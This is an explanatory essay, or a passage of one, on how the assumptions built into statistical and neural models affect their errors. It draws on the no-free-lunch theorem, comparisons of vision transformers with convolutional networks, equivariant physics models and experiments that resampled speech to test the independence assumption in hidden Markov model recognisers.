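Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, made the dependence on truth explicit for a broad class of models, measuring error by log loss. They fit the same model with the same parameters in different ways, so the methods differ only in the criterion. If the model is true, the generative fit has the smaller estimation error in large samples. In their smallest example, with one binary input and one binary output, it is three quarters of the discriminative fit's. If the model is false, the discriminative fit is better on both counts: it converges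 to the best member of the class, and it does so faster. (Their "approximation error" includes what the four-part split calls criterion mismatch.)

The difference in speed comes from the slope of the log loss at each fit's limit. With n examples, the estimated parameters typically deviate from their limit by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The discriminative fit's limit minimises log loss, so the slope there is zero and a small deviation raises the loss only in proportion to its square, or 1/n. If the model is false, the slope at the generative fit's limit is usually not zero, so a small deviation changes the loss in direct proportion, by about 1/√n. The loss can fall as well as rise, which is one way that estimation error can be negative. For the discriminative fit, if the model is true, estimation raises the loss by an average of 1/(2n) per parameter, whatever the model's structure.

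Liang and Jordan warn against reading too much into such limits. If the model is only very slightly misspecified, they would expect the generative fit still to do better at moderate sample sizes, much as the line stays ahead on the nearly straight bus route until 4,800 delays.

They also tested the theory by labelling each word of *Wall Street Journal* text with one of 45 parts of speech. Their model had about two million features and, when fitted generatively, was essentially a hidden Markov model. On real text, where the model is certainly false, the discriminative fit labelled 95.6 per cent of test words correctly and the generative fit 93.5 per cent. They then used the fitted generative model to produce artificial sentences, for which the model is true by construction, and repeated the comparison. This time the generative fit was more accurate, at 89.8 per cent against 87.9 per cent.

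The theory predicts this reversal, but the experiment changed the size of the training set as well as whether the model was true. The real training set had 38,000 sentences and the artificial one had 1,000, and a generative fit tends to do relatively well on small samples even when the model is false. Training both fits on 1,000 real sentences would have shown how much of the reversal came from making the model true.

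## Do flexible methods really assume less?

Any method that predicts unseen cases has to go beyond its data, and something has to determine how. This applies to deep learning too, although engineers often describe it as doing without a model. Shlezinger and Eldar (2023), in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, write that such systems "do not rely on mathematical modeling" and learn their mapping from data. That is true of explicit models, such as the one that gives the wristband its five parameters.

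In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), the computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued that a learner cannot generalize without assumptions. Suppose a learner knows only that some rule labels every case yes or no, and it considers every possible rule. Training eliminates the rules that conflict with the data. For any case outside the training data, each remaining rule that labels it yes is matched by another that labels it no and agrees with the first on every other case. The remaining rules therefore split evenly, and the learner has no grounds for a prediction. Mitchell called any basis for choosing between rules, other than their fit to the training data, a bias, and concluded that a learner without bias can only repeat what it has seen.

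### What the no-free-lunch theorem averages over

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, extended the point from one unbiased learner to all learners. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl and 2⁸ = 256 ways of labelling them tasty or not. Someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all. Four labellings fit this experience, because each of the two untried kinds could be tasty or not. Whatever a learner predicts for those two, it is right about both under one labelling, right about one under two labellings, and wrong about both under the fourth, so its average error across the four is one half.

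The theorem generalises this count. For any learning algorithm A and any training sample S that leaves some inputs unseen,

average over all labellings f of [error of A(S) on inputs outside S] = 1/2

when there are two labels and every labelling has equal weight. Labels may also be random given the inputs, in which case the average runs over all possible label probabilities. The inputs themselves can follow any distribution.

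The no-free-lunch result depends on which errors one counts and how one scores them. If errors on training inputs counted too, a learner that memorised its data would beat one that ignored them. Under squared error, with labels 0 and 1, always predicting 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 averaged over all labellings, while predicting 0 or 1 gives 0.5, so learners that predict values near 0.5 do better. With right-or-wrong scoring, even cross-validation has no general advantage. Wolpert compared it with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the algorithm that did worst on held-out data, and showed that, loosely speaking, each wins on as many labellings as the other.

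Weighting every labelling equally is a strong assumption. It implies that after six unpleasant bowls the chance that the seventh is tasty is still 50 per cent, and that it would be the same after six million. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that anyone who accepts this assumption has assumed that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert never justified it. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, had already described the uniform distribution as a mathematical tool and denied that the theorems are an argument for it. He concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the problems it is applied to. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a weaker conclusion that needs no distribution over problems. They agree that for every algorithm that uses only data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well.

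### Real data are far from uniform

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Micah Goldblum and colleagues replied to the theorem by measuring how far real data are from uniform. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given string. A very short program can print a million zeros, but most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. Fewer than one random string in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If the labels of a real data set can be shortened by much more than that, they almost certainly did not come from a uniform distribution.

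One can compress a dataset's labels by storing a trained network in compressed form, along with corrections for its wrong predictions. Goldblum and colleagues did this for two standard image datasets and a range of tables, and for most of them the total was well below the length of the raw labels.

They then tested whether networks favour simple patterns even on data they weren't designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained a convolutional network on the images. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, so the network's built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together is false. The network still predicted new rows well. A bound on its test error, based only on its training error and compressed size, came close to the actual test error. This shows that a network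 with an unsuitable architecture can generalise, but not that it predicts as well as a method designed for tables.

The bias towards simplicity is present before training. In one experiment, copies of the language model GPT-2 with random parameters generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary digits, which were simpler on average than sequences of coin tosses. Trained models favoured simple sequences more strongly.

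Wolpert had already answered arguments of this type. A proof that simple hypotheses deserve more weight, he wrote, assumes a particular distribution over problems and then shows that some algorithms do better under it, which the theorem allows. The two sides therefore agree that a network's success rests on an assumption. Goldblum and colleagues add that this assumption holds for so many real problems that a single learner can handle most of them. They also point out that this has limits, because a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, does a bounded amount of computation on each input and so cannot carry out many algorithms that are very short to write down.

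### Where a network's assumptions sit

*The Relativity of Induction* (2020) traces a network's bias to its architecture, its initial weights, the optimisation algorithm, the training procedure, the regularisation and the loss function. The data belong on the list too. In practice a deep method makes assumptions in at least seven places:

- Training and test data. Low training error is a guide to new cases only if both come from the same source.
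- Architecture. The recurrent network for the wristband applies the same W, u and c in every minute, so its rule for updating its memory never changes during the night.
- Optimiser. The starting point and the algorithm affect which of the many well-fitting parameter settings training reaches.
- Data augmentation. Engineers add altered copies of the training examples with the same label. Mirroring a photograph of a cat is harmless, but mirroring a letter b turns it into a d.
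- Loss function. Given unlimited data, a network trained on squared error predicts the average, and one trained on absolute error predicts the median. For the exponential waiting times in the previous section, these are 10 and 6.9 minutes.
- Pretraining data. A network that has already learned from one collection of text or images brings that collection's regularities, and its labellers' judgments, to the next task.
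- Simulator. A controller that practises in a simulator learns the simulator's physics, and TabPFN, a network for tables, learns from artificial tables whose generator its designers wrote.

Researchers disagree about how much the optimiser contributes to the success of deep networks, which many attribute to stochastic gradient descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter settings at random until one fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively. If these results hold, most of the inductive bias lies in the architecture, because far more of the settings that fit the training data generalise well than badly.

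### Constraints and preferences

Wilson distinguishes two kinds of bias. A hard constraint, which he calls a restriction bias, removes some patterns from the model. A soft bias keeps every pattern available but favours some of them, so the learner chooses a disfavoured pattern only when the data require it. His example is a polynomial with terms up to the fifteenth power and a penalty that grows with the power of the term. If the points lie on a straight line, the penalty keeps the fit straight, and if they lie on a complicated curve, the model uses the higher-power terms. In his simulations, this polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial, at every sample size and on every problem he tried.

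The bus route of the previous section shows how this works. One analyst fitted a straight line to the average delays at 50 stops, which is a hard constraint, and another estimated each stop separately. Suppose a third analyst fits the line and then moves each stop's estimate a fraction w of the way from the line towards that stop's own average. The excess error is

2/n + 48w²/n + 0.09(1 − w)²

where the terms are the cost of estimating the line, the noise that the separate averages let in, and the part of the line's misfit that remains. The best fraction is w = n/(n + 533). With 100 recorded delays the estimates stay close to the line, and with 10,000 they almost ignore it.

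| Recorded delays (n) | Straight line | Separate averages | Soft preference for the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.110 | 0.500 | 0.096 |
| 500 | 0.094 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.092 | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The third analyst does at least as well as the other two throughout, but only because the strength of the preference is right. An analyst who thought the line missed the true averages by 0.1 minutes instead of 0.3 would use w = n/(n + 4,800). The excess error would then be 0.065 at 1,000 delays and 0.012 at 10,000, both higher than when each stop is estimated separately. A false soft assumption therefore still adds error, but the added error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, while the straight line's error never falls below 0.09.

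A standard result in learning theory, which Wilson uses, puts a price on both kinds of bias. Before seeing any data, give every possible predictor h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training cases. The number of parameters does not appear. Suppose the predictor that fits the data has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, roughly the weight of a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to describe. To guarantee with 95 per cent confidence that its test error is within five percentage points of its training error, one needs about 139,000 cases. At 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ one needs about 1.4 million. A hard constraint gives the predictor a weight of zero, and no number of cases is enough. These figures are upper bounds, and a learner may need far fewer cases, but they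 show the difference between an expensive pattern and an impossible one.

Wilson concludes that hard constraints are unnecessary and arguably undesirable. He cites residual pathway priors, which add a flexible route alongside a constrained one and make the constrained route the default. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they are rotated, networks with a soft preference for this symmetry did as well as networks that had it built in. Where the symmetry was only approximate or absent, the networks with the soft preference did much better. Goldblum and colleagues found something similar when they blended a small convolutional network, which did better on small image collections, with a larger transformer, which did better on a large one. With a penalty that favoured the small network, the blend matched the better of the two on each collection.

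### LeCun, Manning and the case of images

In February 2018 Yann LeCun, known for his work on convolutional networks, and Christopher Manning, who studies language, debated at Stanford how much structure designers should build into a network. According to See (2018), who moderated the discussion, both thought structure necessary, but Manning called it a "necessary good" and LeCun a "necessary evil". Manning argued that structure lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. He said that language is recursive, so networks for language should be too, but admitted that the right structure is hard to choose and that recursive networks had had mixed success in his own field. LeCun held that any structural assumption is wrong for at least some of the data. He claimed that a network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train, and guessed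 that convolutional networks might be obsolete in ten years.

Convolutional networks for image recognition apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which assumes that nearby pixels matter most to each other and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer on. The model keeps some built-in structure by applying the same weights to every patch, but it has to learn from the data which patches are neighbours.

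Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained transformers and convolutional networks on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million pictures from a Google collection of 300 million, and on the full collection. They kept the training settings fixed and measured how accurately a simple classifier could label ImageNet, a standard benchmark, using the learned features. When both were trained on 9 million pictures, a small transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that needed similar computation, but from 90 million on it did better. The largest transformer reached 88.55 per cent accuracy on ImageNet after further training, against 87.54 per cent for a large convolutional network trained on the same collection. The transformers also learned some of what convolution builds in, as neighbouring patches ended up with similar position codes. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training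 trumps inductive bias".

Later work found that much of the transformers' lead came from how the models were compared, although the result looks like the crossover on the bus route, with convolution as the false assumption. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) started from a standard convolutional network and adopted the transformers' design choices one at a time, except attention, the mechanism by which patches exchange information. The resulting network competed well with transformers in accuracy, scalability and robustness. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) observed that many papers had compared transformers with weak convolutional baselines, typically the original ResNet design, trained with far less computation. They trained a stronger convolutional design on about four billion labelled pictures, tuning only simple settings such as the learning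 rate.

| Network | Type | Estimated training cost (thousand core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

Smith and colleagues took the transformers' accuracies from earlier papers and estimated how much computing they needed on a type of chip for which engineers had optimised the convolutional network. The comparison is therefore too rough to settle differences of a tenth of a percentage point, but it rules out a large disadvantage for convolution, even with billions of pictures. *CoAtNet* (2021), a hybrid of convolution and attention, had already reached 90.88 per cent accuracy after training on three billion pictures.

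Convolution may remain useful even with so much data because its assumptions are nearly true of photographs, and because convolutional networks do not enforce them strictly. These networks shrink the picture, for instance by keeping every second pixel. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes which pixels the network keeps, and so changes its response. Wilson reports that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently to shifts than convolutional networks, although nothing in their design requires it.

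### Built-in symmetry in physics and chemistry

In physics the built-in assumptions can be exactly true, in which case the only argument for removing them is that they take too many resources to use. For example, if a network predicts how objects move, rotating its input should rotate its prediction in the same way, a property called rotation equivariance. Engineers can build this property into the network, or they can train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the data so that it learns the symmetry.

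*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, chosen to resemble it as closely as possible, on simulations of three to ten rigid objects that fall and collide. One set of experiments fixed the computing budget and varied the amount of distinct training data by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant transformer needed less data, but adding rotated and shifted copies to the ordinary transformer's training data largely closed the gap. Another set made data effectively unlimited and varied the budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The equivariant transformer had the lower error at every budget, by a similar factor each time.

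These results support both sides of the Stanford debate. Built-in structure saved data, as Manning said. The ordinary network could make up the difference in data but needed more computation to reach the same error, much as LeCun had predicted. However, the comparison favours the equivariant network because Brehmer and colleagues measured computation by counting theoretical operations. For the same count, the equivariant network could take almost ten times as long to train, partly because it used the hardware less efficiently. The ordinary transformer also had some symmetry built in, since reordering the parts of a scene did not affect its predictions.

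*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found a larger effect in networks that predict the forces between atoms. Error usually falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ, where C is the computing budget. If two designs have the same exponent a, the ratio between their errors stays constant, as in the rigid-object experiments. In the force-field networks, designs with richer rotational symmetry had larger exponents, so their lead grew with scale. With exponents of 0.30 and 0.25, for example, a thousandfold increase in computation would increase the ratio between the errors by about 40 per cent.

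By contrast, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 3 (Abramson et al., 2024) uses an ordinary architecture with data augmentation instead of an equivariant one. So does a leading method for generating the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. Brehmer and colleagues report that the designers of both systems had found no benefit in equivariance. Equivariant networks are usually more complicated, and a simpler network's speed on the available chips can make up for having to learn the symmetry. This is the practical side of Sutton's argument, and it applies even though the symmetry assumption is true.

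Networks that learn a symmetry tend to learn it only approximately. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) examined small transformers trained on altered copies of three-dimensional shapes. After training with rotations, both layers responded almost identically to a shape in any orientation, and training on more altered copies made the responses more uniform.

### What "fewer assumptions" can mean

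A method's number of parameters is a poor measure of how much it assumes. Wilson argues that larger networks often have stronger biases than smaller ones, since they can be compressed into less memory after training, and larger language models favour simple sequences more strongly. By this argument, we can infer little from the recurrent network's 10,301 parameters about how much it assumes.

In one exact sense, a method assumes less than another if it can represent every predictor the other can, and some more. By this definition, a fully connected network assumes less than a convolutional one, because deleting some of the fully connected network's connections and forcing others to share the same weights produces the convolutional network. But the definition doesn't rank most pairs of methods, including random forests and recurrent networks, and it doesn't account for how strongly each method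 favours some patterns over others.

The weight P(h) gives a more useful definition. Data can overrule an assumption if the patterns it disfavours still have positive weight, because a finite amount of data is then enough to learn each one. Given enough nights of wristband data, the recurrent network would learn that people wake more readily towards morning, which the two-state model could not learn from any number of nights. This makes "assumption-light" a meaningful description of the network, but overruling its assumptions can still take a lot of data. Even 9 million pictures were too few for the vision transformer to do without convolution, and a pattern that requires too much data is out of reach in practice.

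More data can outweigh a preference built into the architecture, but it can't correct every one of the seven assumptions listed. A network trained on squared error will learn to predict the mean even if the user needs the median. A million more wristband recordings that begin at nine in the evening would leave the network just as wrong about the nurses on the night shift.

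## Did false independence assumptions cause the errors of classical speech recognisers?

Speech recognition is the field where researchers have tested most directly whether a false assumption caused a classical model's errors. Hidden Markov models dominated the field from the 1980s. They assume output independence, meaning that each reading depends only on the current state, and nobody believed this was true of speech. In *Ouch*, Cohen and Wegmann (2013) found that nearly all commercial and research recognisers still used these models, and they called the results "maddeningly brittle". Around 2010, Steven Wegmann, Larry Gillick and a few colleagues had begun to measure how much the false assumption hurt performance. Neural networks later replaced the recogniser piece by piece, removing the assumption in stages, so this history gives a second way to judge how much harm it did.

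### How a recogniser of 2010 worked

A recogniser of that period described the sound every 10 milliseconds by a list of numbers called a frame, typically 39 of them. Thirteen summarised how much energy the sound had at different frequencies, and the other 26 recorded how fast those thirteen were changing and how fast the change itself was speeding up or slowing down. The recogniser then searched for the word sequence w that made this product as large as possible:

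f(x | w) × P(w)^κ

Here x is the whole sequence of frames, and f(x | w), the acoustic model, gives the probability of those sounds if the speaker said w. To compute it, the recogniser looked up each word's sequence of phones, or individual speech sounds, in a pronunciation dictionary. Each phone had a hidden Markov model with three states, roughly for its beginning, middle and end, and engineers used different models for the same phone depending on the neighbouring phones. In the simplest systems, each state had one normal distribution over frames. P(w), the language model, gives the probability of the words themselves, usually estimated from counts of how often each word follows the one, two or three words before it.

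In real speech, one frame carries a lot of information about the next even when the state is known, because a speaker's deep voice is present in every frame and the mouth moves smoothly. The recogniser treats the frames as independent given the state, so it counts the same evidence many times. If a vowel lasts ten frames and each frame favours "ship" over "sheep" by 2 to 1, the model multiplies these into odds of 1,024 to 1, although ten nearly identical frames may provide little more evidence than one. Naive Bayes overcounted in the same way when a hospital had recorded a fever twice.

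Engineers corrected for this crudely with the exponent κ, the language-model scale. Wegmann and Gillick routinely set it to 16 for newspaper sentences. Raising P(w) to the sixteenth power selects the same words as taking the sixteenth root of the acoustic probability, so the scale in effect divided each frame's acoustic log-probability by 16.

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is its word error rate. A program aligns the transcript with what the speaker said, counts the smallest number of substituted, deleted and inserted words that account for the differences, and divides this by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please call the office before noon" and the recogniser writes "please call office before new moon", it has deleted "the", inserted "new" and substituted "moon" for "noon". That makes three errors in six words, or 50 per cent. The rate can exceed 100 per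 cent because there is no limit on insertions.

### Artificial speech that obeys the assumptions

Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, took it as common knowledge that the independence assumptions were false and asked, "Is their falsity actually crippling the results we are obtaining?" To find out, they constructed test speech for which the assumptions were true.

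They trained a recogniser on 66 hours of people reading sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and tested it on about an hour from 18 other speakers. The recogniser was deliberately simple, with 1,500 states and one normal distribution for each, and its word error rate was 18 per cent. They then replaced the test recordings in two ways.

1. Simulation. They took the correct transcript of each test sentence, looked up the states it passes through, let the model decide how long to stay in each state, and drew every frame from that state's normal distribution. This artificial speech satisfies all of the model's assumptions.
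2. Resampling. They let the model assign every frame of the real recordings to a state and put all the frames for one state into an "urn". They then built each test sentence by drawing frames at random, with replacement, from the urns of the states it passes through. The frames are now real sound, with whatever odd distribution real sound has, but they are independent of one another.

The error rate fell from 18 per cent to 0.2 per cent (16 errors in the whole test set) on the simulated speech, and to 0.5 per cent on the resampled speech. Real frames fit the normal distributions badly, and the model's scores for them varied almost three times as much as they would have if the distributions had been right. But when the frames were independent, the false assumption of normal distributions added only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate. Wegmann and Gillick concluded that dependence between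 frames was a big source of the errors on real speech.

Wegmann and Gillick took fully resampled sentences, which had an error rate of 0.6 per cent, and put back only the first real frame of each stretch that the model spent in one state. These stretches averaged 3.4 frames, so fewer than a third of the frames changed, but the error rate rose to 5.7 per cent. The restored frames were usually several places apart, so the dependence between them reached across states.

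Resampled sentences combine frames from many speakers, which might make them unnaturally easy to recognise. When Wegmann and Gillick drew frames only from the sentence's own speaker, the error rate was 2.0 per cent, still far below 18 per cent. They cautioned that the urns for single speakers were small, so they often drew the same frame again, which reintroduced some dependence.

A follow-up, *Don't multiply lightly* (Gillick, Gillick and Wegmann, 2011), started from fully simulated speech and replaced one simulated component at a time, such as the time spent in each state, with the real one. The independence assumptions again caused far more errors than anything else.

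### Putting the dependence back in longer pieces

The fullest results come from recordings of meetings at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, where participants wore microphones while a distant microphone in the room also recorded them. *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR* (Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues, 2013) used about 20 hours for training and 58 minutes for testing. It built the same simulated and resampled speech as before, then filled the urns with longer and longer pieces, first all the consecutive frames of one state, then whole phones, then whole words. Frames keep their natural dependence within a piece but are independent across pieces, so each step restores dependence over a longer stretch of time.

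They did this under three conditions. In two, they trained and tested the recogniser on speech from the same kind of microphone, close in one and distant in the other. In the third, they trained it on close-microphone speech and tested it on distant-microphone speech. The table gives the word error rates in per cent.

| Test speech | Close microphone | Distant microphone | Trained on close, tested on distant |
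|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated from the model | 1.4 | 1.8 | 43.0 |
| Resampled frames | 1.9 | 3.4 | 59.9 |
| Resampled states | 9.6 | 23.2 | 75.8 |
| Resampled phones | 21.4 | 45.5 | 80.6 |
| Resampled words | 37.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 |
| Real speech | 44.7 | 71.4 | 84.7 |

In the close-microphone column, replacing the normal distributions with real frames raises the error rate by half a percentage point. Restoring the dependence within a state multiplies the error rate by five, and resampling longer pieces raises it further at each step. Error rates for the distant microphone follow the same pattern but are higher. The final step, from resampled words to real speech, also switches from training to test recordings, because the urns held training speech. This probably matters little, since frames from the training and test recordings gave the same error rate of 0.5 per cent in the newspaper experiment.

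The errors in the third column have a different cause. The simulated speech there comes from a hidden Markov model fitted to distant-microphone recordings, so its frames are independent and normally distributed, exactly as the recogniser assumes. The recogniser still makes 43.0 errors per hundred words, because the same speech sound produces different numbers at a distance and the distributions it learned from close-microphone speech are centred on the wrong values. Parthasarathi and colleagues blamed the 39 features, which change too much when the microphone moves. A standard remedy, shifting the means of the model's distributions to suit the new recordings, cut the errors to 15.4 per hundred words, which was still eleven times the rate for matched simulated speech.

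They concluded that under mismatched conditions the features caused as many errors as the model did. The two effects are about equal whichever is added to simulated speech first. Changing the microphone first adds 41.6 points and restoring the dependence between frames then adds 41.7, while restoring the dependence first adds 43.3 points and changing the microphone then adds 40.0. A recogniser that modelled this dependence perfectly would therefore still have failed badly when the microphone changed. Wegmann said in the 2013 talk that he had expected the independence assumptions to explain everything, and that this result surprised him.

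### The puzzle of discriminative training

The research had begun with a different question. By 2010 the best recognisers no longer chose their parameters by maximum likelihood. They used discriminative training, in particular a criterion called maximum mutual information, which for each training recording x with correct transcript w raises

log [ f(x | w)^(1/κ) P(w) / Σ_v f(x | v)^(1/κ) P(v) ]

where the sum runs over w and its competitors. Maximum likelihood raises only f(x | w), the probability of the sounds given the right words. Discriminative training raises the probability of the right words compared with the wrong ones, so it can make the recorded sounds less probable as long as the competitors lose more. Woodland and Povey, in *Large Scale MMIE Training for Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition*, had already shown significant gains with up to 265 hours of telephone speech.

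On the *Wall Street Journal* test, ten passes of this training cut the word error rate from 18 to 12 per cent. The training changed only the parameter values, keeping the same states, normal distributions and independence assumptions. In theory, such a change can help because the likelihood criterion loses its advantage when the model is false. Wegmann and Gillick wanted to know which false assumption the training was compensating for, and how it could do so without changing that assumption.

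Researchers trained and tested a recogniser on simulated speech for which the model was true, so they expected discriminative training to achieve nothing. Instead, 100 passes cut the error rate from 2.0 to 0.7 per cent. They had left the language-model scale at its usual 16 out of habit, although the right value for truly independent frames is 1. When they set it to 1, maximum likelihood gave an error rate of 0.2 per cent and discriminative training brought no further improvement. In the first experiment, discriminative training had compensated for the wrong scale by slightly adjusting many means and variances.

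Wegmann and Gillick then tested uneven errors in the weighting of acoustic scores. Again using simulated speech, they left the scores of vowels and silence unchanged, multiplied those of half the remaining phones by 0.8 and multiplied those of the other half by 0.6. The error rate rose from 0.84 to 32.4 per cent, and 100 passes of discriminative training brought it down to 0.93 per cent.

They use this to explain the gain on real speech. A long vowel produces many highly correlated frames, so its evidence is counted too often and can outweigh that of a short consonant. This imbalance varies from sound to sound, so a single exponent for the whole recogniser cannot correct it. Discriminative training can correct it by adjusting each state's means and variances, of which a model with 1,500 states and 39 features has 117,000. Wegmann, Gillick and Gillick (2012), in *Discriminative training for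 speech recognition is compensating for statistical dependence*, supported this explanation with resampling experiments on a related criterion. A year later, Wegmann said he still did not completely understand how the compensation worked.

### What the resampling experiments cannot show

The experiment changes the speech and leaves the model alone, so the fall from 44.7 to 1.4 per cent doesn't estimate how many errors a model without the false assumption would avoid. Independent frames carry more information than dependent ones, so even f*, the best possible predictor in the earlier division of excess error, would make fewer errors on resampled speech than on real speech.

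A small example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a device must tell two equally likely words apart from 16 readings, which average +0.5 for one word and −0.5 for the other. Each reading also includes a shift from the speaker's voice, which is constant throughout a recording, and noise that is independent from one reading to the next. The shift and the noise each have a variance of 0.5. A model that wrongly treats the readings as independent adds them up, chooses a word by the sign of the total, and is wrong 24.6 per cent of the time. If each reading instead comes from a different recording, the shifts average out and the same model is wrong 2.3 per cent of the time.

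The independence assumption causes none of the 22 percentage points of error that an analyst who ran only these two tests would blame on it. A model that represented the shared shift correctly still could not separate it from the word, so it would also add up the readings and make the same mistakes.

The newspaper experiments contain evidence that part of the effect arose because the later frames in each state give a recogniser much less information in real speech than in resampled speech, whatever model it uses. Wegmann and Gillick also tested sentences in which they repeated the first frame of each state until the state changed. Using the actual later frames instead of these copies cut the error rate for resampled speech by 86 per cent, from 4.4 per cent to 0.6. For real speech it cut the error rate by only a quarter, from 23.8 per cent to 17.7.

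Listeners raised the point at the 2013 talk, in a discussion recorded by SuperLectures. One compared the resampled speech to hearing ten people say a word once instead of one person saying it ten times. Another said that the experiment had changed the data to fit the model, and that the error rate to expect from an improved model was an open question. Wegmann agreed and said he was not claiming that a model of the dependence would match the error rates on resampled frames.

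The same recogniser also improved a great deal while keeping its independence assumptions. Giving each state a mixture of ten normal distributions instead of one cut the error rate from 18 to 12 per cent, as much as discriminative training had, even though the assumption about the shape of the distributions had seemed almost harmless on resampled speech. Larger models with other refinements brought the rate below 6 per cent. Wegmann and Gillick thought this was close to the best that a single hidden Markov model trained by maximum likelihood could do, and they attributed the remaining 5 per cent to dependence. By their account, the false independence assumption caused about 5 points of error in a good recogniser, although it had seemed to cause more than 17 in their simple one. Even the 5 points are only what they believed, since they did not build a model that removed that error.

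Other researchers had tried to build recognisers that relaxed the independence assumption. Bilmes (1999), in *Buried Markov Models for Speech Recognition*, kept the hidden states but let some features of a frame depend directly on others, choosing the links from dependences in the training data. Segmental models treated a whole phone as one unit and so dropped the assumption that frames are independent. A member of the audience in 2013 said that these models had always worked worse than ordinary hidden Markov models, at least on their own. Wegmann replied that nobody had a quantitative understanding of why they failed. A model with truer assumptions but more to estimate can perform worse than one with false assumptions, as the bus company's straight line showed, so these failures do not show that the independence assumption was harmless. But nobody had yet used the resampling results to build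 a better recogniser.

### Neural networks inside hidden Markov models

The first big improvement after these experiments came from keeping the hidden Markov model but replacing its normal distributions with a neural network. Researchers had built such hybrids by the early 1990s and largely abandoned them, and by 2013 neural networks were back in favour. In a hybrid, the network uses the sound to estimate the probability of every state in each frame. Dividing each estimate by the state's overall frequency gives a value that can replace the old acoustic probability. The states, the dictionary and the language model remain.

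*RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) compares normal mixtures with a recurrent network on LibriSpeech, a collection of 960 hours of English audiobooks. On the noisier of its two test sets, a carefully adapted system with normal mixtures had a word error rate of 23.1 per cent. Replacing the mixtures with a recurrent network, with the same language model, reduced the rate to 10.0 per cent, and discriminative training reduced it further to 8.8 per cent.

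The network partly relaxed the independence assumption, because it read the recording in both directions before scoring any frame and could allow for a speaker's voice or a neighbouring sound. But the recogniser still multiplied one score per frame and still overcounted the evidence. Lüscher and colleagues got the best results with a language-model scale between 11 and 13, not far from the 16 used in the older systems.

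### Dropping the frame-by-frame model

End-to-end recognisers also do without the hidden Markov model. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) trains a network to output a letter, a piece of a word or a "blank" at each time step. It merges repeated symbols, deletes the blanks and adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that leave the same transcript. CTC makes no assumption about how the sounds arise, but according to *Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017), it assumes that its outputs at different time steps are independent given the sound. Suppose a recording fits "sail" and "sale" equally well. The third letter is then equally likely to be "i" or "l", and the fourth "l" or "e". If the network chooses them independently, half of the probability goes to strings that are not words, such as "saie".

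Engineers usually compensate for the independence assumption by adding a language model, which makes the choice of each word depend on other words. *Relaxing the Conditional Independence Assumption of CTC-based ASR* (2021) instead describes a network that feeds provisional predictions from its middle layers into its later ones. The assumption makes recognition faster, because a network that treats its outputs as independent can produce them all at once.

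Transducers relax the assumption by letting each output depend on earlier ones as well as on the sound. Attention models go further. They write the transcript one piece at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on the whole recording and on every piece so far:

P(a₁…a_M | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | a₁, x) × … × P(a_M | a₁…a_{M−1}, x)

This is an identity that holds for any probabilities whatever, so an attention model contains no independence assumption at all.

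In 2019, Lüscher and colleagues built hybrids and attention models in the same laboratory, and the attention models did worse. If the independence assumptions had been the main obstacle, one would expect attention models to have outperformed hybrids at once. The table gives word error rates in per cent on the noisier test set. The first two rows use baseline systems, in which only the hybrid had a separate language model. In the third row, both have a strong neural language model.

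| Training speech and systems | Hybrid | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours, baseline systems | 18.6 | 40.8 |
| 960 hours, baseline systems | 10.0 | 15.4 |
| 960 hours, best systems | 5.0 | 9.3 |

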